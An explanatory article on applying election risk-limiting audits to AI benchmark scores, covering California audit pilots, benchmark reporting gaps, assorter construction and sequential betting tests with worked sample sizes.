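# Risk-limiting audits of reported AI evaluation scores

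## What a reported score is and what a risk-limiting audit does

A risk-limiting audit checks a reported election result against the paper ballots. Officials draw ballots at random, read them by eye, and keep drawing until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count. Officials first used the method in California in 2008, and seven US states now require it.

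Companies that develop AI models also publish results, as scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Buyers, regulators and researchers rely on these scores, and often the company that built the model also ran the test. An outsider who doubts a score can take it on trust or pay to run the whole benchmark again. Adapting the election procedure would add an option in between, which is to re-run a random sample of the questions, stop early if the evidence for the score is strong, and re-run everything if it isn't. Whether the procedure works for benchmarks depends a good deal on how the score is produced.

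### From test questions to a published number

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for deciding whether each response is right. GPQA-Diamond has 198 items, which are multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and in each the model must fix a reported problem in a real Python software project. A trial is one attempt by a model at one item. Models often respond differently to the same item on different occasions, so evaluators commonly run several trials of each item, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

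The harness is the software, prompts, tools and budgets used to run the model on an item. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which presents items and records results, from an agent harness, which lets the model use tools and act over many steps. Both matter to an auditor because a change in either can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even a plain multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, which use four different prompt templates and three different default settings for the randomness of the model's output.

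A score also depends on which model answers the tasks, and that may not be clear from the model's name. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists Anthropic's reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of technical work at a computer's command line, as 88.0 for Claude Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Claude Fable 5. The two share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The gap comes from a safety filter in Fable 5 that hands some tasks to an older model partway through. Because of the same filter, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis got the older model's answers on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

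The grader comes last and decides whether a response is correct. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program usually picks out the chosen letter, and for SWE-bench Verified, a program runs the project's own software tests. Other benchmarks use a person or a second AI model that applies written criteria. A model grader can mark the same response differently on two occasions, so grading adds its own noise.

In its *New Report* on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST describes the usual reported score as the proportion of correct outputs across the items. A model that gets 150 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right on a single run scores 75.8%.

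When a developer tests its own model, it controls nearly all of this. It chooses the harness, runs the model on its own machines, runs the grader, and decides which run to publish. Outsiders usually write the items, but the developer decides which to use. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure trouble. Nothing about this suggests bad faith, but a score on 477 items comes from a slightly different test than a score on all 500.

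Readers seldom get the settings they would need to re-run an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and checked which settings were reported with them. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list needed for a re-run. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published reports. The outside parties had given 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers none. Of all pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had only one reporter, often an outside tester. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, though that threshold doesn't account for chance variation. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark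 Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Why election officials go back to the paper

Elections have had a similar problem for longer, because machines count most American ballots and can make errors that nobody notices. In Humboldt County, California, an election database silently dropped 197 ballots. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) use this case in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* to argue for checking machine totals against paper records that voters had the chance to verify.

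Under the definition endorsed by the American Statistical Association, an audit is risk-limiting if any reported outcome that a complete recount would overturn is very likely to get one, with the minimum probability set beforehand. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that the US National Academy of Sciences also recommends these audits.

Officials set the risk limit in advance. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines it as the greatest chance that the procedure fails to correct a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of being corrected. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* warns that people often misread the figure as the chance that the final result is wrong. It can't be, because the reported winner either won or didn't, and the only randomness is in which ballots the auditors draw.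 If a county's machines never make a mistake, an audit with a 10% risk limit will never confirm a wrong winner.

Auditors work in rounds. In each round they examine some ballots, use a formula they chose beforehand to judge the strength of the evidence, and then stop or draw more. *RiLACS* (2021) states that the audit corrects a false announced claim with high probability and always confirms a true one, because at worst the auditors count every ballot and get the same answer. Auditors can test not only who won but also whether the margin of victory is as large as officials announced. Testing the margin is closer to auditing a benchmark score, where there is no winner and the size of the number is what matters.

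The full hand count both corrects errors and defines the correct outcome. Officials do not overturn a result based on a sample alone, because an unlucky sample could then replace a correct result with an incorrect one; Hall and colleagues note that doing so is also generally illegal. An outcome is "wrong" if it disagrees with what a full hand count of the paper ballots would show. If somebody has lost or altered ballots, the audit can therefore confirm an outcome that doesn't match the votes people cast.

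### The four California pilots

Hall and colleagues ran the first four such audits in 2008, in three California counties. They set a lenient risk limit of 25% because they mainly wanted to learn how such audits work in practice. The voting systems of the day did not let them check single ballots against machine records. They instead drew batches, such as all the votes one precinct cast by mail, and compared each batch's hand count with its machine count.

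| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Batches counted by hand | Ballots counted by hand | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A (school tax) | 6,157 | 5.1% | 12 of 18 | 4,336 (74%) | None above 4 votes in a batch |
| Yolo County, Measure W (school tax) | 36,418 | 51.4% | 6 of 114 | 2,585 (7%) | One vote in each direction |
| Marin County, Measure B (county posts) | 121,295 | 19.1% | 14 of 544 | 3,347 (3%) | None |
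| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 16 of 152 | 7,105 (27%) | Up to 8 votes in a batch |

All four audits confirmed the reported outcome without a full count. The county-wide vote on Measure B was about twenty times the size of the vote on Measure A, but its audit required fewer hand-counted ballots. A wide margin greatly reduces the sample an audit needs, and a large contest does not need a proportionally large sample.

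Measure A is small enough to follow the reasoning to the end. The tax needed two thirds of the vote and cleared that bar by 298 votes. The auditors left two batches out of the draw and assumed the worst about them, which could account for 195 votes of the margin and left 103 to protect. Sixteen batches remained, eight from polling places and eight from the post. If every one of those overstated the margin by 4 votes or fewer, the total error could not exceed 64 votes, and the measure had passed. So a wrong outcome required at least one batch with a larger error. The auditors drew six of the eight batches in each group at random. The chance that such a draw misses a single bad batch is

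C(7,6) / C(8,6) = 7/28 = 25%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With two or more bad batches the chance of missing them all is lower still, so 25% is the worst case. None of the twelve batches was off by more than 4 votes, and the count stopped there. Had the sample failed to confirm the result, the protocol called for a full hand count.

In Santa Cruz the auditors found an unusual number of discrepancies because the hand counters had included provisional ballots (cast by voters whose eligibility officials still had to check) and the machine totals had not. The auditors could not tell which differences came from provisional ballots, so they treated every difference as an error, and the audit still confirmed the reported result. Re-running a benchmark under slightly different conditions also produces differences that look like errors.

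Counting the ballots was cheap, at 35 to 51 cents each in the three contests with published costs. Preparing the data was more trouble, because election software could not export results in a usable form and the statisticians spent hours retyping and repairing tables before they could calculate anything.

### What a spot check lacks

Most audit laws at the time required a simpler procedure, in which officials hand-counted a fixed share of precincts or machines, such as 1% of precincts in California. Most of these laws had no provision for expanding the count, even if the sample turned up large errors.

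Hall and colleagues put more weight on the duty to continue such a check than on its sample size. In 2008, Boulder County, Colorado, held an audit that its designer called risk-limiting. The audit had a large chance of finding at least one error if an outcome was wrong, and it did find errors in some contests, but the plan had no rule for what to do next. An outside laboratory is in much the same position if it re-runs a few dozen benchmark items, gets a lower figure and publishes it.

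Hall and colleagues describe a deliberately crude alternative in which officials choose contests by lottery and count them in full, regardless of what any sample shows. Under their example formula, a statewide race with a 1% margin would have a 15% chance of a full count. The lottery needs no statistics during the audit, and it still limits risk in a minimal sense because every wrong outcome has a known chance of being corrected. It is wasteful because correct outcomes have the same chance of a full count. A proper risk-limiting audit uses the sample to avoid most of that counting when the reported outcome is correct.

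State laws still differ on whether an audit must continue. Vermont's audits are not binding on official results, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*. Minnesota's are binding and can lead to a full recount, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. But Hall and colleagues did not count the Minnesota law of their day as risk-limiting, because it used the same triggers regardless of the margin.

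Colorado authorized pilots in 2009 and ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. As of 2026, the MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require risk-limiting audits, six that have piloted them and three that let officials opt in, while 36 require traditional audits, generally of a fixed share. States' own reports put the number requiring risk-limiting audits slightly higher. In the corrected figures of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey v2* (2026), 24% reported requiring one, which is consistent with nine of 38 states. There is no national standard to settle the difference, according to the Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025).

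### Matching the parts

Searches of AI research papers up to December 2026 found no published scheme that applies the whole procedure to benchmark scores. Several recent papers audit related properties of benchmarks and scores, but they don't aim to confirm a developer's reported score at a stated risk. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) looks for leaked answers and faulty scoring, in one step by searching the web for solutions to 20 coding tasks. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests whether a score depends on the exact wording of the questions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looks for defects in the tasks, such as vague instructions and brittle graders.

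Election statisticians have the sampling methods for a risk-limiting audit of AI evaluation scores, and AI evaluators have the harnesses and, in some cases, stored results for each item. The table puts these parts together.

| Election audit | Audit of a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Ballot | Item |
| Machine's reading of a ballot | Developer's original trial on an item, with its grade |
| File of machine readings, one per ballot | Item-level record: the developer's list of outcomes, one per item |
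| Reported winner | Reported score, restated as a claim such as "the score exceeds 75%" |
| Margin of victory | Distance between the reported score and the figure in the claim |
| Hand reading of a sampled ballot | New trial on a sampled item, graded afresh |
| Risk limit | Risk limit: the greatest chance of confirming a claim that a full re-run would show to be false |
| Full hand count | Full re-run of every item |
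| Paper trail | No obvious counterpart |

In an audit that uses machine readings of individual ballots, the voting system must commit to those readings before anyone draws the sample. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting at remote sites, states this condition explicitly. Without it, a cheat could wait for the draw and correct only the readings of the sampled ballots. For the same reason, a developer would have to publish its item-level record before the draw.

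The last row of the table is the hardest to apply to AI testing. A paper ballot exists before the audit starts, the voter could look at it, and its marks stay the same however often people read them. The nearest equivalent is the transcript, the complete record of what a model did in a trial. An auditor can fairly check the grader by regrading old transcripts, but the developer produced them, and regrading cannot establish which model wrote them. Running the items again produces new answers, which is more like asking everyone to vote again than rereading the ballots. If only the developer holds the weights, the new answers come from its own servers, so the audit depends on the developer's systems. US voting system guidelines rule out that kind of dependence on software. As the MIT Election Lab explains, an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result.

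## Stating the score as a claim that sampling can test

A second run of the same model rarely gives exactly the same benchmark score. If every shortfall counted as an error, about half of all honestly reported scores would fail. So the auditor has to decide in advance how far short a full re-run must fall for the reported score to count as wrong. Before that, the auditor has to know what the score is an average of.

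### Which items, and what each is worth

The population is the list of items that the score covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a benchmark's fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of the latter have added uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happened to include. A risk-limiting audit can test only benchmark accuracy, because it needs a finite list to sample from and the option of re-running every item on it. The wider universe includes questions that were never written, so it can't be listed or run in full.

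Each item then needs a value between 0 and 1. With one trial per item, the value is 1 if the grader marks the answer correct and 0 if not. With several trials, the developer needs a rule for combining them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that the choice of rule changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any item on any attempt, and makes five attempts at each. Its expected score is 60% if the developer averages the attempts, 68% if an item counts as solved when most attempts succeed, and 99% if one success is enough. The developer could honestly report any of these scores, but an auditor who averaged the attempts when the developer had required only one success would wrongly find a large overstatement.

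Chance also moves the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, model the outcome on an item as a true value plus random error, with further terms for the wording, the settings and the surroundings. If a model has an 80% chance on each of 500 items, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

Averaging five trials per item cuts this to 0.8 points. These figures are upper limits for a model that averages 80%, because items it always or never solves add no randomness.

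A full re-run under the developer's stated rules would produce a list of values x₁, x₂, …, x_N, one for each of the N items. The score under audit is the average of this list, μ = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N. Re-running a sample of the items reveals part of the list.

### The claim and its opposite

Take a benchmark of 500 items on which a developer reports 80%, or 400 correct answers, from one trial per item. The auditor and the developer agree on a tolerance of 5 points and a risk limit of 5%. The claim is then μ > 0.75, which means that a full re-run would find at least 376 correct answers. The opposite statement, μ ≤ 0.75, is the null hypothesis, and the audit tries to reject it. In the formal definition that *RiLACS* gives, the risk limit requires that

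P(the audit ever rejects the null hypothesis) ≤ 0.05 whenever μ ≤ 0.75.

The word "ever" matters because the auditor looks at the evidence repeatedly and could stop after any item.

The auditor starts by assuming that the model falls short of its reported score and looks for evidence that it doesn't.

The claim needs some tolerance because a model's score varies by chance between runs. With no tolerance, a model with exactly an 80% chance on each item would fall short of 400 correct answers on almost half of its re-runs. If the same model took the whole benchmark twice, its second score would still be at least 5 points below the first about 3% of the time. A wider tolerance makes the audit cheaper but its confirmation less informative. Sometimes the decision that depends on the score determines the threshold. If a buyer requires 75%, for example, the auditor can test that figure directly,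 whatever the developer reported. The parties should fix the threshold before the draw, since an auditor who could widen the tolerance afterwards could pass almost any score.

### Turning a claim into an average above one half

Election auditors also have to test many kinds of claim, because voting systems differ. Stark, the statistician who introduced risk-limiting audits, found a common form for most of these claims. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020), he assigns each ballot a non-negative number, chosen so that the claim is true exactly when the average over all ballots exceeds one half. He calls the rule that assigns the numbers an assorter, and the method is known as SHANGRLA, after the title's initials.

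To test the claim that Alice beat Bob in an election, an audit counts a ballot for Alice as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0, and any other ballot as ½. The same rule works for the claim that model A beats model B on a benchmark. The last column below gives an invented example in which A scores 80% and B scores 76%.

| Result on the item | Value | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct | 1 | 50 |
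| Both are correct | ½ | 350 |
| Neither is correct | ½ | 70 |
| Only B is correct | 0 | 30 |

The average is (50 + 210)/500 = 0.52, so A is ahead. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' values on item i, the assorter is

(aᵢ − bᵢ + 1)/2,

and its average exceeds one half by half of A's lead. The formula also works when the values are fractions. If A solves an item in three of five trials and B in two of five, the item counts 0.6. Stark uses a version of it for elections in which voters award points to candidates.

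A claim that the score exceeds a threshold t, such as 75%, needs a different assorter. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that covers any simple additive claim like this one.

1. Rewrite the claim so that an average has to exceed zero. Here the average of xᵢ − t must be positive.
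2. Find the lowest value that a single item can take. A wrong answer gives −t.
3. Add t, so that no value is negative, and divide by 2t, so that the dividing line falls at one half.

The result is xᵢ/(2t). With t = 0.75, a correct answer counts as ⅔ and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.533 if a full re-run would give 80%, and exactly one half if it would give 75%. The same formula fits the Marin County school tax that needed two thirds of the vote, with each yes vote counting as ¾.

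Other claims need only small changes. For "A beats B by more than 3 points", the recipe gives (aᵢ − bᵢ + 1)/2.06, and the average in the example above drops to 0.505, still above 1/2. When a low score is the reassuring one, as on a test of dangerous skills, the auditor swaps the roles of right and wrong answers. For "the score is below 20%", a wrong answer counts 0.625 and a correct one 0.

The values must have a known ceiling. Without one, as Stark notes, a single extreme value could make the result wrong, and ruling that out would take an impractically large sample. The percentage of correct answers has a ceiling, but an agent's profit in a simulated business does not unless the benchmark's rules cap it.

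Once a claim is in this form, the statistical test only has to determine whether the average of a list of bounded numbers exceeds one half. A more efficient test for this improves the audit of every such claim.

### Several claims at once

A developer that says its model leads four rivals is making four claims, one against each rival. Statisticians usually apply a stricter limit when they run several tests, because each test is another opportunity for a fluke. This case doesn't need one. The auditor tests each claim at the full 5% and confirms the lead only after rejecting all four null hypotheses. If the model actually trails one rival, then

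P(the audit confirms all four) ≤ P(the audit confirms the false one) ≤ 5%.

The other three tests can only make a wrong confirmation less likely. The same is true of testing whether a reported score of 80% is accurate to within 5 points, which means testing both "above 75%" and "below 85%".

"At least one of these 20 records is real" is a different kind of statement because one success is enough to confirm it. Suppose all 20 records are false and the auditor tests each on a separate sample at a 5% risk limit. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each record at 0.25% keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but every test then needs stronger evidence. Blom and colleagues point out that SHANGRLA has no built-in way to handle either/or statements. The same problem would arise if a developer had 20 scores audited and advertised only those that passed.

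Joint claims can also require a larger sample, because the audit can't stop until it has confirmed the claim with the narrowest margin. Blom and colleagues estimated sample sizes for the 2016 local elections in Hesse, Germany, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes and any leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders. Limburg-Weilburg had about 67,000 ballots. At a 5% risk limit, officials could check the seats that parties had won before the leftovers with about 879 ballots. Checking every seat would take a full count, because the remainders that decided the last leftover seat (24,267 and 24,205 votes) differed by only 62 votes, and a single ballot could carry 71.

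Leaderboards have the same difficulty. If two models score 80.0% and 79.8% on 500 items, they differ by one item, and confirming their order would require re-running nearly all the items. Confirming that both exceed 75% would require re-running far fewer.

### How developers have reported one benchmark

Such a claim is hard to write down when settings are missing or methods change between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, developers have changed nearly every part of the method. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, and five for Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used its 477-task subset from o3-mini onward and averaged four trials for o3-mini. Google averaged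 ten trials for Gemini 3.

Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't change its expected value, so it mainly affects how tight the tolerance can be. New tools, more reasoning or a different voting rule can change the expected value itself. On AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, OpenAI's voting rule took the majority answer of 64 attempts for o1 and of eight for o3.

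When tasks are missing, an auditor can accept a claim about the smaller population, "80% on these 477 tasks", or insist on all 500. For the wider claim, the auditor can treat missing tasks as Stark treats ballots that officials cannot find, counting each one in the way least favorable to the reported result. If a model answers 382 of the 477 tasks correctly, its score is 80.1%. Counting the other 23 tasks as wrong lowers the score to 76.4%, just above the 75% threshold in the example.

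That is probably too harsh as an estimate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar case, in which the research group leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, which could shift a score by 3.2 points in the worst case. But at least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in other runs, and leaving them out would move GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The worst-case rule is still useful in an audit because it preserves the risk limit without requiring anyone to trust the reason for an omission. It also covers sampled items that the auditor cannot run.

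OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The reporting problem extends well beyond this benchmark. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, 95.6% of results omitted the maximum output length, and 93.9% omitted the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Every result on an agent benchmark omitted the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

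Benchmark authors also omit details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations, and those on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified the software environment by a label whose contents can change later. An auditor might therefore be unable to rebuild the test even if the developer followed the paper exactly.

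### What a developer has to state

For its score to be auditable, a developer would have to publish the following before the draw:

- the benchmark's version and the exact list of items, including any left out and any used to tune the prompts
- the number of trials per item and the rule for combining them
- the exact model version, who served it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the harness, including the version of the code, the prompts, the tools, the reasoning and sampling settings, the limits on tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time, and a fixed copy of the software environment
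- the grader, including the model and written criteria if an AI model does the grading
- the treatment of refusals, time-outs and crashes
- the reported score and the claim to be tested, with its tolerance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to record most of the technical details. It also advises them to tune prompts on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another part, typically 20–30% of the items. On a 500-item benchmark, the reported score would then cover a population of only 100 to 150 items.

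Epoch AI shows that the technical part is feasible. It publishes the prompt, tools, number of tasks, token limits and software environment for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, along with a numbered history of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, environments and token limits together, and models' scores rose significantly. It labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, and its main chart leaves out results from earlier versions.

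## Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

The auditor is testing the claim that a full re-run of the 500 items would score above 75%, and may wrongly confirm it at most 5% of the time. The auditor still needs a rule for when to stop sampling. Checking the p-value after each item and stopping once it falls below 0.05, as many people would, can push the rate of wrong confirmations above 5% within 18 items.

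### Why watching a p-value fails

The p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the model scores only 75%. An auditor can use it safely if they decide beforehand to draw 100 items and check the p-value once. It falls below 0.05 at 83 correct answers, and a 75% model gets at least that many only 3.8% of the time.

An auditor who checks the p-value after every item has many more chances to be fooled. If the first eleven answers are all correct, the p-value is 0.75¹¹, or 4.2%, and the auditor stops. If one of the first eleven is wrong and the next seven are right, the model has 17 out of 18, the p-value is 3.9%, and the auditor stops there. A model with 75% accuracy gets the first eleven right 4.2% of the time and reaches 17 out of 18 the second way 2.1% of the time. The total is 6.3%, which is already over the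 limit, and the auditor still has hundreds of checks left.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study in which the data were checked 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive 37.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a test designed for repeated checks. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. Their guarantee holds only at a sample size chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

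Fixing the sample size keeps the error rate at 5%, but it prevents the auditor from collecting more evidence when the result falls just short. If 82 of 100 answers were correct, the auditor couldn't add 50 items and test again, because the second test could push the error rate above 5%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains a valid test as a gambling game. The auditor starts with one unit of pretend money. Before each item, the auditor bets some of it that the model will answer correctly, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. Nobody can expect to make money at fair odds, so if the auditor's money grows a lot, the null hypothesis is probably false.

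To set the odds, suppose a full re-run would find exactly Nμ₀ correct answers, where N is the number of items and μ₀ is the threshold. In the example that is 500 × 0.75 = 375. The auditor draws items in random order without putting any back, and Xᵢ is the outcome on the i-th item drawn. Before that draw, the correct answers not yet found are spread over the N − i + 1 items not yet drawn, so the chance that the next answer is correct is

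Cᵢ = (Nμ₀ − (X₁ + … + Xᵢ₋₁)) / (N − i + 1).

If 375 of the 500 answers are correct, the chance that the first answer sampled is correct is 375/500, or 0.75. For the second, the chance falls to 374/499, or 0.7495, if the first was correct, and rises to 375/499, or 0.7515, if it was wrong.

The auditor's money after t items is the measure of evidence:

M_t = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − C₁)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − C₂)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − C_t)).

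The size of the bet on the i-th item, λᵢ, must lie between 0 and 1/Cᵢ. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 1 − λᵢCᵢ, so a bet above 1/Cᵢ could make the total negative. A bet below 0 would be a bet that the model fails, which can't support the claim.

The auditor must also choose each λᵢ before seeing the answer, using only earlier outcomes. Otherwise the auditor could bet heavily on every correct answer and nothing on every wrong one, and the money would never go down.

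The auditor stops and confirms the claim as soon as M_t reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit. For a 5% limit, that threshold is 20. If M_t never reaches it, the auditor ends up re-running every item. *RiLACS* notes that the auditor can also switch to a full re-run at any point without increasing the risk.

The same formula works for items worth a fraction and for assorters, where μ₀ is ½.

### Why the risk stays within 5%

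The proof takes four steps. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so the auditor ought not to confirm the claim.

1. No bet is favorable. If a full re-run would find exactly 375 correct answers, the average multiplier on the next item is Cᵢ(1 + λᵢ(1 − Cᵢ)) + (1 − Cᵢ)(1 − λᵢCᵢ), which comes to exactly 1. If it would find fewer than 375, a correct answer is less likely than Cᵢ and the average multiplier is 1 or less.
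2. Choosing when to stop doesn't help. Suppose the auditor quits the first time the money reaches 20, and otherwise plays until the items run out. At every point the only choice is between a bet that isn't favorable and no bet, so the average final amount is at most 1.
3. The money is never negative. If the chance of reaching 20 is P, the average final amount is therefore at least 20 × P.
4. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%.

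Statisticians call a quantity like M_t a test martingale if it starts at 1, never goes negative and stays level on average under the null hypothesis. If it can also fall on average, they call it a test supermartingale. The result in step 4 is Ville's inequality, after the mathematician whose 1939 thesis introduced it:

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof requires the items to be drawn in random order, and each item's outcome must not depend on its place in that order. The items don't have to be equally hard, and their outcomes don't have to follow a bell curve. AI evaluations usually run many items at once. An auditor can also run items in batches, but must enter the outcomes in the order the items were drawn. Items that finish quickly may be easier, so entering outcomes as they arrive could let an auditor confirm the claim on a run of easy items.

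### The polling audit, worked by hand

A polling audit uses only the reported total and the results of re-running the sampled items, whereas a comparison audit also uses the developer's record of which items the model got right.

The arithmetic is simplest if the auditor puts each item back after drawing it, because Cᵢ then stays at 0.75. If an item comes up twice, the auditor reuses its first outcome. The best fixed bet for a model that really scores 80% is λ = 0.267. With that bet, a correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.80/0.75, or 1.067, and a wrong answer by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

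Suppose the first four answers are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The evidence starts at 1 and moves to 1.07, 1.14, 0.91 and then 0.97. One wrong answer cancels about three and a half correct ones. Even with no wrong answers, the evidence would need 47 answers to reach 20.

If 80 of every 100 sampled answers are correct, the evidence doubles about every hundred draws. It is near 2 after 100 draws and 16 after 400, and it reaches 20 at about draw 430. If the model really scored 75%, the evidence would halve about every hundred draws.

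The general formula divides the logarithm of the target by the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence at each draw. If a full re-run would score p and the threshold is t, then

draws ≈ ln(1/α) / [p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))].

In the example this is 3.00/0.0070, or 428. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the average stopping time of such a test follows this formula closely when the target is high. Individual audits vary a lot. Roughly half would finish within 330 draws, and about 6% would take more than 1,000.

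The 430 draws cover about 289 different items because many are repeats. An auditor who samples without replacement avoids the repeats. As correct answers accumulate, a model that scores 75% on the benchmark would have fewer left, so each new one is stronger evidence against that score. If 80% of the sampled answers continue to be correct and the auditor adjusts the bets, the evidence reaches 20 at about item 235.

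The auditor still has to re-run nearly half the benchmark to confirm a score to within 5 points. If the auditor accepts a 10-point tolerance, so that the claim is "above 70%", the sample falls to about 116 draws with replacement, or 95 items without replacement.

An auditor who samples without replacement can also reach certainty before checking all 500 items. Once the auditor has seen 376 correct answers, the full score must exceed 75%, however the model did on the remaining items. A model that scores 80% reaches that count at about item 470, so an auditor who wanted no risk at all could skip only about 30 items.

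### Wald's test and its descendants

The use of ratios like 0.80/0.75 and 0.20/0.25 is much older than election audits. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a test that multiplies such ratios, each comparing how likely an outcome is under two competing hypotheses. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

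Wald's test also has a lower boundary, at which the tester accepts the null hypothesis and stops. *AgentAssay (2026)* applies this two-boundary test to AI agents, with one boundary for passing an agent and another for failing it. A risk-limiting audit has no lower boundary, because only a full re-run can overturn a reported score.

In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates applied Wald's test to ballots. BRAVO compares a tie with a vote share slightly below the one officials reported. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, using the slightly lower share protects against the case where the reported winner won by less than reported.

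The same trouble can arise with a benchmark. Suppose the developer reports 80% and a full re-run would give 78%, so the claim "above 75%" is true. An auditor who bets as if the score were 80% loses too much on each wrong answer, and would need about 2,400 draws with replacement. If the full re-run would give 77.5%, the evidence would shrink on average, and the audit would probably end in a full re-run, which would confirm the claim. A poor choice of bet therefore makes the audit more expensive without raising the risk of confirming a false claim.

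Stark's *ALPHA (2022)* reduces this waste by updating the estimated vote share from the ballots already examined. It also allows sampling without replacement, which BRAVO doesn't. The auditor can instead split the starting money among many bet sizes and add up the winnings. *RiLACS* develops this approach for audits that don't rely on reported totals. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities (2026)* combines these tests, one for each seat.

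An auditor can also play the game against every possible score at once, one game for 70%, another for 71%, and so on. The scores whose games have not yet reached 20 form a range, and as more items come in the range narrows. Statisticians call this a confidence sequence. With a 5% risk limit,

P(the range ever excludes the true score) ≤ 5%.

The auditor confirms the claim when the bottom of the range passes 75%. An audit stops at the same item whether it uses the range or M_t, but a buyer learns more from the range than from a bare confirmation. The range also stays valid if the auditor keeps sampling past that point to estimate the score more precisely.

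Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. Hsu and Shekhar build confidence sequences for a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They estimate the model's probability of answering correctly, averaged over the questions, which differs slightly from the score on any one full re-run.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, compare models with the same kind of betting test and 1/α rule. They tried to find the top five of 15 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Their method needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than an earlier sequential method, and dropping models that no longer affected the answer reduced the number of runs further. They treat the questions as draws from an endless supply, so their guarantee applies to performance on questions of that kind, not to the score on a finite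 list.

### What determines the cost

As in the California pilots, the sample size depends mostly on the margin, which here is the gap between the true score and the threshold. Halving the tolerance means the audit needs about four times as many draws. The risk limit matters much less. Tightening it from 5% to 1% raises the number of draws from 428 to about 660, and loosening it to 10% lowers the number to about 330.

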